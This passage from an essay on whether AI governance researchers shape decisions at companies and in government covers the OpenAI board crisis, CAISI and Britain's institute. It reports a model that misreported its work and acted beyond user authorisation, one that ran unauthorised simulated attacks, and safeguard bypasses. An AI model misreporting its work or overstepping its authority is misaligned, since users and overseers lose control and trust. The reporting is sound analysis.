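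Companies can also influence their own regulation. Ahlawat and colleagues discuss *legal endogeneity*, the process by which a law's meaning comes from the practices of the organisations it regulates. A vague law leaves companies to decide what compliance involves, and courts and regulators may later accept the companies' procedures as proof of compliance. Legal scholars have described this in employment discrimination and privacy law. If it happens with AI, a framework with weak thresholds could become the legal standard as easily as a strict one.

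SB 53 leaves the most important choices with the companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the law covers reporting but gives the state no authority over deployment. The paper also calls voluntary commitments by frontier companies the weakest institutional design in its sample, because companies choose the scope of their own policies and the people affected have no way to contest a launch.

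In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had lasted less than two and a half years. Under the new policy, the company would not necessarily hold back if a competitor was close behind. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish and explain important changes to their frameworks, but still allows the changes.

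Supporters of the change can argue that a pause by one company would do little good if others carried on, and that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. Still, the policy seemed like a constraint largely because of the original pledge. Counting the decisions that insiders influenced also doesn't show whether they made the company safer, because staff who work on these policies may be as influential when they help remove a commitment as when they write it.

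### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

If most inside jobs give researchers little influence because they lack authority, a seat on OpenAI's board should have given them more. The non-profit board controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Helen Toner, a governance researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was one of its six directors in 2023. She was a part-time director and didn't work in the company day to day, but no governance researcher has had more formal power at a frontier AI company.

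On 17 November 2023, four directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes, and the dismissal would have failed if Toner's seat had belonged to someone who supported Altman.

The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in firing Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board.

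The directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but that authority wasn't enough because the company's value lay in its employees, who could resign. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, since they could go together and continue much the same work. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. If the directors had insisted on their decision, they might have lost nearly all the staff.

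The directors also failed to explain themselves. Toner later said Altman had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that two executives had brought them evidence of his behaviour. Employees heard none of this while deciding whether to sign the letter. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, but it could also have exposed the executives and brought legal trouble.

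The board depended on those executives because part-time directors have great authority but little information. Most safety staff know much more about the company but have little power to act on it. The dismissal required both the directors' authority and the insiders' information. When Sutskever changed his mind, the directors lost their most important ally inside the company.

The case is a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The immediate dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, completed in March 2024, the board did not dismiss him because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees might be more sympathetic to a board that refused to approve one launch and published alarming test results to justify its decision. But the board would face the same difficulty if most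 of them still wanted to launch.

In the settlement, the directors got Altman to agree to an investigation, and he stayed off the board until it ended. It is unclear whether the affair made OpenAI more or less careful. If the board had not dismissed Altman, Toner and McCauley might have kept their seats and used them to influence later decisions. But Toner has said that the board had already found it very difficult to oversee Altman, so those seats may have carried less influence than they seemed to.

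Review boards in finance and health have a formal power to say no, as OpenAI's directors did. The people these boards overrule can't easily escape by moving to a competitor, because competitors have similar rules, but OpenAI's directors had no such industry-wide rules to support them.

### The superalignment team

When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the next four years. Because the promise didn't cover later additions, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the company had 100 units at the time and 1,000 a few years later, the team's 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the total.

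In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. When Leike resigned that month, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

Few safety teams have started with better prospects. Sutskever had helped found the company, ran its research and, for the team's first four months, sat on its board. He and Leike still had to ask for chips from people who also had products to run. The critic who doubted that Shlegeris's ten employees would ever get 3 per cent of a company's computing power could point to this team, which could not get the computing power the company had publicly promised it, even with a leader at the top of the company.

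OpenAI might have spent even less on this research if it had never made the promise, and the team did publish some work before it closed. The team was also weak in 2024 for a specific reason, since Sutskever had just joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive. But a team that depends so heavily on one leader's standing isn't secure, as the participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* also found.

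Brundage, whose 2017 guide had encouraged people to seek influential posts at AI companies, left OpenAI in October 2024. He had been its senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence, and the company split up his team when he left. By his own account, he had done much of what he set out to do there, including starting the programme that brought in outside experts to red-team models and leading work on the first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. OpenAI still publishes system cards.

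Closing a safety team doesn't always reduce its members' influence. Someone who moves to a product team may hear about problems earlier and get them fixed more easily. But the closure may leave nobody with the time or duty to look at the company's decisions as a whole. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes of the 2024 departures that no external mechanism takes over when a company's internal safety governance fails.

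### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests. Critics had often said that a company under commercial pressure would not do this. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was worse in two ways, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a summary by the Greek news site reporter.gr of the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, starting tasks without permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this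 might be unsafe.

Jain said that a model that always stops to ask for permission will seem lazy, while one that pushes past every obstacle may do something nobody wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026). She added that the company's bar was extremely high for models it shipped to users.

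The public reports do not identify who made the decision. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) says that researchers became concerned during internal testing. Jain explained the outcome, and given her job, she probably had a part in it. But Cyprus Mail and reporter.gr both attribute the decision to the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group advises on serious risks and senior leaders decide. If something similar happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety staff made a recommendation and someone above them, perhaps Altman, accepted it. The staff may have had to fight for it, or that person may have agreed at once.

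Several things made the recommendation easier to accept. After the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, OpenAI was investigating its own safety failures, had installed new monitoring, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman had publicly called for slower AI development, and another embarrassing incident would have badly hurt the company. The participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that product teams listened to them at times like this.

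A product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have objected to the model, because businesses that pay for an AI agent don't want it to lie about its work or use services without permission. The test results also showed that the model was worse than the one before it, which is an easier argument to win than one about how safe a model should be in absolute terms. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

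Even so, the decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also doubts the cynical explanation that OpenAI wanted to make its technology sound impressively dangerous, because investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. However, OpenAI lost less than the word "scrapped" suggests. InfoCity reports that it plans to use the same underlying model for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series.

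Safety staff probably did affect this decision, though more by making the problem visible than by winning an argument. Someone had to decide, well before October, that OpenAI should measure whether a model stays within its authority and tells the truth about its work. Without those tests, the leaders might have seen only that the new model wrote better and finished more tasks, and customers would have discovered the problems. In the 2023 interviews, measurement was the part of the job that staff controlled best and that most often led nowhere, but it was apparently enough to stop a launch at OpenAI in September, when people there were unusually nervous.

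Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice but should not have been the one to make it. Its leaders could decide differently next time, and nothing obliges Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Anthropic to be as careful. If one of them releases a model with the same faults, OpenAI's staff will have changed their own company's decision but done little to protect the public.

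## Whether inside researchers change what governments decide

OpenAI's safety staff could help stop one company's model, but a government can make every company follow the same rule, so an official who influences that rule may achieve much more than a company employee. However, government decisions involve many more people, and the next government can undo them.

Ben Buchanan was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before he became an AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked elsewhere in the same administration, called Buchanan one of the chief architects of the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023. Few governance researchers can point to a policy achievement as large. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office,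 in January 2025.

### Ways into the US government

80,000 Hours describes several routes into government, and each gives a researcher a different kind of work and a different problem.

| Route | Typical work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | Setting strategy and priorities | Usually requires ties to the president's party; ends with the administration |
| Civil service post | Carrying out policy | Reaching a senior post takes years |
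| Lawmaker's personal staff | Many subjects, of which AI may be one | Almost always partisan |
| Committee staff | Drafting laws in the committee's field | Partisan, and harder to get |
| Fellowship | A temporary place in an agency or congressional office | Many require an advanced degree |

Someone who has donated to one party may find many government jobs closed while the other party is in power. Many people spend those years at think tanks or at contractors such as RAND. Most federal posts also require US citizenship, and some need a security clearance that can take many months. Researchers therefore can't count on joining the government in time for an important decision.

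80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into government, because they offer experience, pay, training and contacts. Two of the best-known fellowships in technology policy are the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices.

No published evaluation of these fellowships seems to include a comparison group, so their effect is uncertain. ML4Good, which runs training courses in AI safety, counts about 150 of its roughly 400 former participants as working in the field, some of them at the European Union's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, but some or all of them might have got there without the courses. A fellowship could learn more by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, or by choosing at random among equally good finalists. These comparisons would still only measure the effect on fellows' careers, not whether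 the fellows changed any decisions.

### Who pays for the experts

American law, mainly the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets an outside institution pay for someone to work full-time in the federal government. Stanford lent Reich to the government this way. He said that people from other countries find the practice mystifying and that he finds it rather strange himself. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

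Experts paid by outside funders are very useful to an agency with no money, but the arrangement gives the funders some say over which experts the agency has. In 2023, Politico criticised the role of philanthropically funded fellows in Washington's debate about AI. If a foundation pays for ten people mainly concerned about catastrophic risks, and nobody pays for ten concerned about discrimination in hiring, Congress will hear more about catastrophic risks, even if no fellow takes orders from a donor.

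Defenders can answer that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work, and that an elected politician still makes the decision. They can also say that Congress has few technical experts, so without fellows it would depend more on company lobbyists. These are good replies to the charge that donors control fellows, but weaker replies to the charge that they influence who becomes one, because an office can choose only among the people somebody has offered to pay for. Congress could reduce that influence by paying for its own experts. In the meantime, disclosing who pays would at least let colleagues take the funding into account.

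### The US AI Safety Institute

Reich went to the US AI Safety Institute, which was probably the American government's most direct attempt to bring in AI researchers. In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to let the government test new models before release. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at Britain's AI safety summit that November. Its main job was to design and run those tests.

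Congress never authorised the institute or gave it money, so the Department of Commerce started it with what Reich called "couch change" from its own budget. Reich arrived in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano, and thought he was about the fifth person there. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He took charge of developing the tests, which mainly covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and whether a model could copy itself and operate without human help. By the summer the institute had about 20 or 25 staff.

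The institute could inform policymakers but could not make rules itself, so even its best work had to persuade somebody else before it changed a policy. Reich also wanted to use the institute's standing to make AI research a more mature profession. He contrasted it with biomedicine, where scientists shunned a Chinese researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos, and said he had yet to hear of an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm. That was a large ambition for a team of this size, and any results would be hard to trace to the team.

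Reich thought the companies had agreed to testing easily because it served their interests. They could say that outsiders had checked their models, and an official test might help protect them if something later went wrong. This worried him, because the public might think the institute was certifying models as safe when it had tested only for a few specific dangers. Its staff kept saying that they were not a certification agency, but a government testing body can still give a company credibility it hasn't earned, as an eminent recruit can.

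He left on 17 January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but he was using up his sabbatical, didn't know what would happen to the institute, and had other projects to finish before he went back to teaching. The loan had made him easy to hire, but it also made it easy for him to leave just as the institute was about to need people who could explain its work to a new administration.

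### What survived the change of administration

Two months later, Reich believed that the vast majority of the staff recruited under Biden were still at the institute and that no company had withdrawn from the testing arrangement. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left. Reich thought the institute's fairly narrow focus on national security had helped, since Trump's officials had as much reason as Biden's to fear biological weapons and cyberattacks. Later that year the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its title, but kept the testing.

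People outside government had helped to create this focus. Reich said that advocates who talked about human extinction in the mid-2010s got little attention from security officials. They began to speak of catastrophic risks instead, and someone built a demonstration of how AI might help a person make a biological weapon, which officials took seriously. Reich presented this as his impression and couldn't say whose idea it was. If he is right, outsiders chose the framing under which the insiders' work later survived.

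CAISI went on to test Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek, and published its findings. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials praising CAISI for its standing with American companies and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue and, as far as possible, publish its findings, because the centre's future was in doubt. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with researchers and developers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, and Budd had seen reports that the centre had orders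 to stop publishing its findings.

The institute may therefore have declined for the same reason that Reich says it survived. Once officials regard a danger as a matter of national security, the intelligence agencies have a strong claim to the work, and they are used to keeping their conclusions secret. Researchers who presented AI risk in these terms to get officials' attention probably didn't intend this result. They may still have been right to do it, because an institute that talked about broader harms might not have lasted until 2026.

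The centre also lost its leaders. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the government. On either account, he had no time to influence anything. If the second is right, he lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it, which is a serious warning for anyone who plans to work at a company first and in government later.

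His replacement was Chris Fall, a scientist who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The White House named the Commerce Department among the participants, but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

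By October, the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House.

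AP found that some people feared politicians would alter or bury the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen. The officials may get more chances to advise decision-makers but find it harder to tell them anything unwelcome, and the public will have no independent report to compare with the government's decision.

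### The ban on Anthropic's models

The centre's best opportunity to affect a large decision came in June 2026, while its position was weakening. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards meant for the public. The ban applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, and the company shut off customers' access to both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says the ban followed a report from Amazon, which had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

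The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable. Politico reported that Fall was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

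So government researchers were probably involved in an important decision while it was still open, as Dafoe hoped experts would be in a crisis. They could give Lutnick a technical answer within days because the staff and testing arrangements already existed. But he might have lifted the ban without them. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, and Lutnick also had a commercial reason to act, since he said the approval strengthened American leadership in AI. The favourable verdict also comes from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

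If CAISI's researchers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic's wording suggests, they probably weren't the people who wanted the ban. Perhaps nobody asked them until it was in force, or someone overruled them. Either way, they would have had more influence over how the government ended the ban than over whether it imposed one.

Gold observed that the ban and the negotiations showed the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. Reich had argued a year earlier that too few people were preparing ambitious policies that a government could adopt straight after a catastrophe, compared with the many who worked on gradual change. Outsiders can write such plans, but somebody inside the government has to know they exist.

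### Britain's better-funded institute

Britain's institute has been much more secure. It grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023, and it continued when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on AP's estimate that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth as much. This money allowed the institute to recruit experienced people from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its research director, Yarin Gal came from Oxford, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI.

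Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, replacing it with "security". Reich thought little had changed beyond the branding. The institute has continued to publish some of its results, including those on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, whereas the American centre stopped publishing.

The clearest evidence that the institute's work has changed anything concerns a company, OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI said the British team had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies. It also said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the systems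 the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI might eventually have found these faults itself, and it had an interest in making the partnership look good. Still, a specific repair followed a specific report, which is better evidence than most claims about influence have. The testers didn't need legal authority, because OpenAI had no reason to want the faults. Their influence would face a much harder test if they reported that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

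It is harder to name a decision that British ministers would have made differently without the institute. Its staff brief officials privately and its reports are part of a large debate, so a minister who becomes worried about AI and cyberattacks may have heard about the danger from the institute, an intelligence agency or the newspapers. Britain has shown that a government can hire good researchers and keep them, but it is less clear whether they have improved its policies.

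### Private advice in France

Some non-profit staff work so closely with officials that they are almost insiders. Charbel-Raphael (2026) describes this work from his own experience in *The invisible side of AI governance*. He moved from technical AI safety into policy about two years before writing it and co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

He distinguishes three ways to conduct a meeting with a policymaker. In "bazooka" mode, a visitor delivers a prepared message regardless of what the official needs. A "useful assistant" listens, finds out what the official is working on that month, and sends a helpful note or introduction, even if the subject isn't the visitor's main concern. After weeks or months of this, the official may call with a question about AI risk, and the visitor then takes on the third role, a trusted adviser who can speak frankly.

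Charbel-Raphael started with the "bazooka" approach and found that the "useful assistant" approach got further. He thinks the bazooka can work with legislators, because there are hundreds of them and one bad meeting does little harm. But perhaps three or four people matter in the executive, and they all know each other. That makes a bad meeting especially harmful in France, where AI policy depends heavily on the executive. For instance, the president's office decides what an international AI summit will look like, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide the work of the French AI safety institute and the agenda for France's G7 presidency. He therefore puts executive briefings first, though with three times the staff he would gladly assign a third of them to legislators.

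He applies the same reasoning to international bodies. There is no world parliament, so most negotiations are between government representatives. Even the European Union's AI Act, which a parliament helped make, will depend on how well the AI Office carries it out and whether commissioners are willing to fine companies during a diplomatic crisis.

He estimates that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. He guesses that the share is around 90 per cent for policy work inside administrations. These are estimates of effort and don't measure what the work achieves, but they help explain why he suspects that funders neglect work they can't read.

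Two of his examples are more concrete. The G7 has a questionnaire for AI companies, and the companies' answers become public. CeSIA helped to add questions about whistleblower protection and about the level at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. The second example is a report on "red lines" for AI that a UNESCO working group was drafting. The draft covered how people use AI but had almost nothing on how AI systems behave, including loss of control. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviour, which the group accepted.

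Anyone with the drafts could check this second claim by comparing them, and the missing section makes it fairly likely that CeSIA's intervention caused the change. But before a paragraph in a UNESCO report can change what a government does, a ministry has to read, adopt and enforce it. Charbel-Raphael also accepts that American opposition could block much of this work until at least 2028.

### Claiming credit and correcting mistakes

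Charbel-Raphael's essay opens by asking who was responsible for a long list of important events, such as persuading the British prime minister Rishi Sunak to take AI risks seriously and negotiating the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. He attributes these events to deliberate effort that the public never saw. A colleague objected that outside pressure might have made it possible for insiders to act. He partly agreed, saying that press coverage had made many opportunities easier to get, but that someone still had to act on them.

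Another critic, who works closely with people in French AI policy, doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes it seemed to share credit for, and said such claims are very hard to measure. Charbel-Raphael answered that he had claimed only a few specific results, and added a note that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of those rooms. The list shows that officials and advisers do important work in private, but not that private work is more effective than public work, because he listed successes and left out the private memos that nobody acted on.

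The same critic raised a more serious problem, that nobody corrects bad private advice. If a researcher publishes a weak argument, others can attack it and the author's reputation may suffer, but a weak memo to a minister's adviser draws no public criticism and does not visibly fail. And if only three or four people matter, one incompetent visitor can make them less willing to see anyone else about AI risk, and the people they ignore may never learn why their emails go unanswered. Charbel-Raphael can hardly dismiss this, because his own case against the bazooka relies on there being so few people who matter.

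Trusted advisers also have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, since they want the official to call again. Charbel-Raphael says an adviser has to explain the real risks at some point or become a sycophant, but he doesn't say when, and there is always a case for waiting until the relationship is stronger. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI, once prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version, which named the risks.

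The critic wanted advisers to keep working with officials but to explain openly what they believe and why, so that trust would rest on the quality of their reasoning. This would help officials who have the time and knowledge to judge the argument, but many don't, which is why they wanted an adviser. An organisation could go further by showing its important memos to an expert who disagrees with it before sending them, or by publishing them after a couple of years, when they are less sensitive and people can see which of its warnings were right.

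## Whether the job changes the researcher's judgement

It is more worrying if people who work inside an organisation stop believing a warning than if they still believe it but soften it to keep an official's trust. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against jobs at frontier AI companies, fearing that new employees would change their minds because of the people around them and not for reasons they would endorse. 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal unlikely, since the leading companies show at least some concern about the risks, but it warned that employees might come to take those risks less seriously.

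A change of mind doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A researcher might join a company thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that its safeguards will fail badly within five years, and two years later put the chance at 10 per cent. Former colleagues may suspect that the company has won the researcher over, while the researcher may feel that they have finally seen how things work.

### Four explanations that look alike

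A researcher whose views change after taking the job may have learned something, for instance by seeing safeguards stop attacks that outsiders never heard about. They may also have absorbed their colleagues' opinions, or reasoned their way towards a belief that serves their financial interests.

The fourth explanation is selection, which applies to groups. A company's staff may be more relaxed about risk than outside researchers because relaxed people are more likely to join and stay. In an invented group of 100 researchers, 50 trust a company and 50 don't. If 30 of those who trust it and 10 of those who don't take jobs there, 75 per cent of the recruits trust it. If three of the trusting recruits and five of the distrustful ones then leave, the share rises to 27 out of 32, or 84 per cent. A survey would show more trust among experienced staff than among new recruits, although nobody had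 changed their mind.

Different observations would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Learning from better information | The change follows a particular event or test result, and outsiders who see the same evidence change their minds too |
| Adopting colleagues' views | People move towards their own team's view, even if it is gloomier, and teams with the same information end up disagreeing |
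| Reasoning towards one's financial interest | Views change more among people with more shares, and change back after they sell |
| Selection | Individuals' views stay much the same while the mix of people changes |

Learning and social influence are hard to separate, because good information often comes from well-informed colleagues. 80,000 Hours accepts that co-workers may change someone's mind with good arguments. One sign of learning is that the researcher can explain the change of mind to a sceptical friend outside the company. But some of the best evidence is confidential, so a researcher who can't explain it may still be right.

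The direction in which recruits' views change is also evidence of why they change. Seeing a company's private test results should make some recruits more worried. If nearly all of them become less worried, either outsiders were too pessimistic or something other than learning is changing their views.

To test whether the job changes researchers' judgement, investigators could ask every applicant for numerical forecasts before the company made any job offers. A year later, they could put the same questions to applicants who narrowly got a job and applicants who narrowly missed one, because comparing these groups would remove most of the effect of selection. They could question the employees again after they left the company. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI governance researchers, so the available evidence comes from other fields.

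### How shares raise the cost of leaving

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments. Anyone who leaves early loses the remaining instalments. People call this "golden handcuffs".

In this invented example, a company grants a researcher shares worth $1.6 million, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year for four years. It also pays a salary of $300,000 a year, while a non-profit would pay $150,000. Leaving for the non-profit would cost the researcher the unvested shares plus the salary difference for the rest of the four years.

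| When the researcher leaves | Unvested shares lost | Salary lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after joining | $1.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |
| After one year | $1.2 million | $0.45 million | $1.65 million |
| After two years | $0.8 million | $0.3 million | $1.1 million |
| After two years, if the share price has tripled | $2.4 million | $0.3 million | $2.7 million |

Employees who leave give up their unvested shares, so leaving gets cheaper every year if the share price stays the same. But if the price triples in the first two years, leaving then costs more than it did at the start. The price is likely to rise fastest when the company's models are becoming much more capable, which is also when a cautious employee has the most reason to reconsider working there. The company can also grant new shares before the old ones finish vesting, so the cost of leaving may never fall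 to zero.

Vested shares create a different problem, because the researcher keeps them after resigning. In the last row of the table, the researcher owns $2.4 million of vested shares and expects another $2.4 million. A damaging safety report that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost them $480,000 on paper. Resigning first would halve that loss. Google's employees can sell vested shares on the stock market, whereas staff at a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

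None of this proves that shares alter anyone's beliefs, since a person can knowingly stay for the money. But someone who joined to reduce the risk of catastrophe will find "my work here matters" a much more comfortable thought than "I am staying for $2.7 million". Both may be true, which makes it easy to stop checking whether the work matters.

### When chance decides which side people are on

Experiments on legal disputes can rule out selection and better information as explanations, because the experimenters assign roles at random and give everyone the same documents. In the best-known, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students played the two parties in a dispute based on a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same witness statements, maps and police reports.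 Each then said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge given the same material had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. The pair had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal costs for every five minutes they failed to agree.

The experimenters told some students their roles before they read the case and others only after they had given their judgements. Landeo's (2014) review of this research, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that pairs who knew their roles first were further apart in their judgements and less likely to settle.

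In the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains the reasoning behind this design: it is easier to interpret new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. If this also applies to careers, a governance researcher's opinion of a company is most reliable before the company offers them a job, so it is worth writing down then.

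The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and one statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success. They also found that the effect on settlements came entirely through each side giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped it.

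An experiment with law students comes closer to the work of a professional adviser. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 students at two leading American law schools worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant, and one acting as a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it, with the justices in between. In most of the classes, students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

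These students gained nothing by predicting a victory for their own side, and they had already finished arguing. Spamann therefore avoids the term "self-serving bias" and suggests that people may adjust their reading of a case until it seems coherent, whether or not they have a motive. This means that an AI company employee who refuses shares removes only one source of distortion. Defending a safety framework to regulators every week might be enough to make its author overrate it.

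Moral judgements can shift as well. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article, describes a study of student court competitions in which participants came to think that the evidence and the moral value of their arguments strongly supported the side they had been given. Spamann notes that the students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, although sides were probably assigned at random at only three of the four law schools.

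People doing safety work may be biased in the opposite direction. According to the same article, psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than psychologists who believed they were working for the defence. Similarly, a company employee whose job is to find dangers may come to exaggerate them, while a colleague who has to defend the company may play them down. A campaigner who spends all day warning legislators about AI may also come to exaggerate the dangers, so staying outside doesn't remove the effect of a role. What a researcher does each day may matter more than who employs them.

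Negotiators with real responsibilities seem to show something similar. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. According to Autor's notes, the survey asked negotiators which other school districts they considered comparable, and the study found their choices self-serving. He cautions that it wasn't an experiment and that negotiators may have given answers that helped their bargaining position. Similarly, an AI company's employee might compare it with its most careless rival while a critic compares it with the nuclear industry, and each would find plenty of evidence for their view.

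### What reduces the bias

Warnings don't seem to help much. Spamann reminded some students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that telling people about the bias had not worked in their earlier research either. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An employee who says "I know the job might be affecting me" may therefore be no safer from bias than one who has never thought about it.

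A more demanding exercise did work. In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students negotiated the motorcycle case, and about half of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own side's arguments.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The study had only 49 pairs, and the effect had to last just half an hour. Still, the exercise takes little effort. Before recommending a launch, a governance researcher could write down the reasons a critic would give for delaying it. Someone whose job is to find dangers could list the arguments for launching before recommending a delay.

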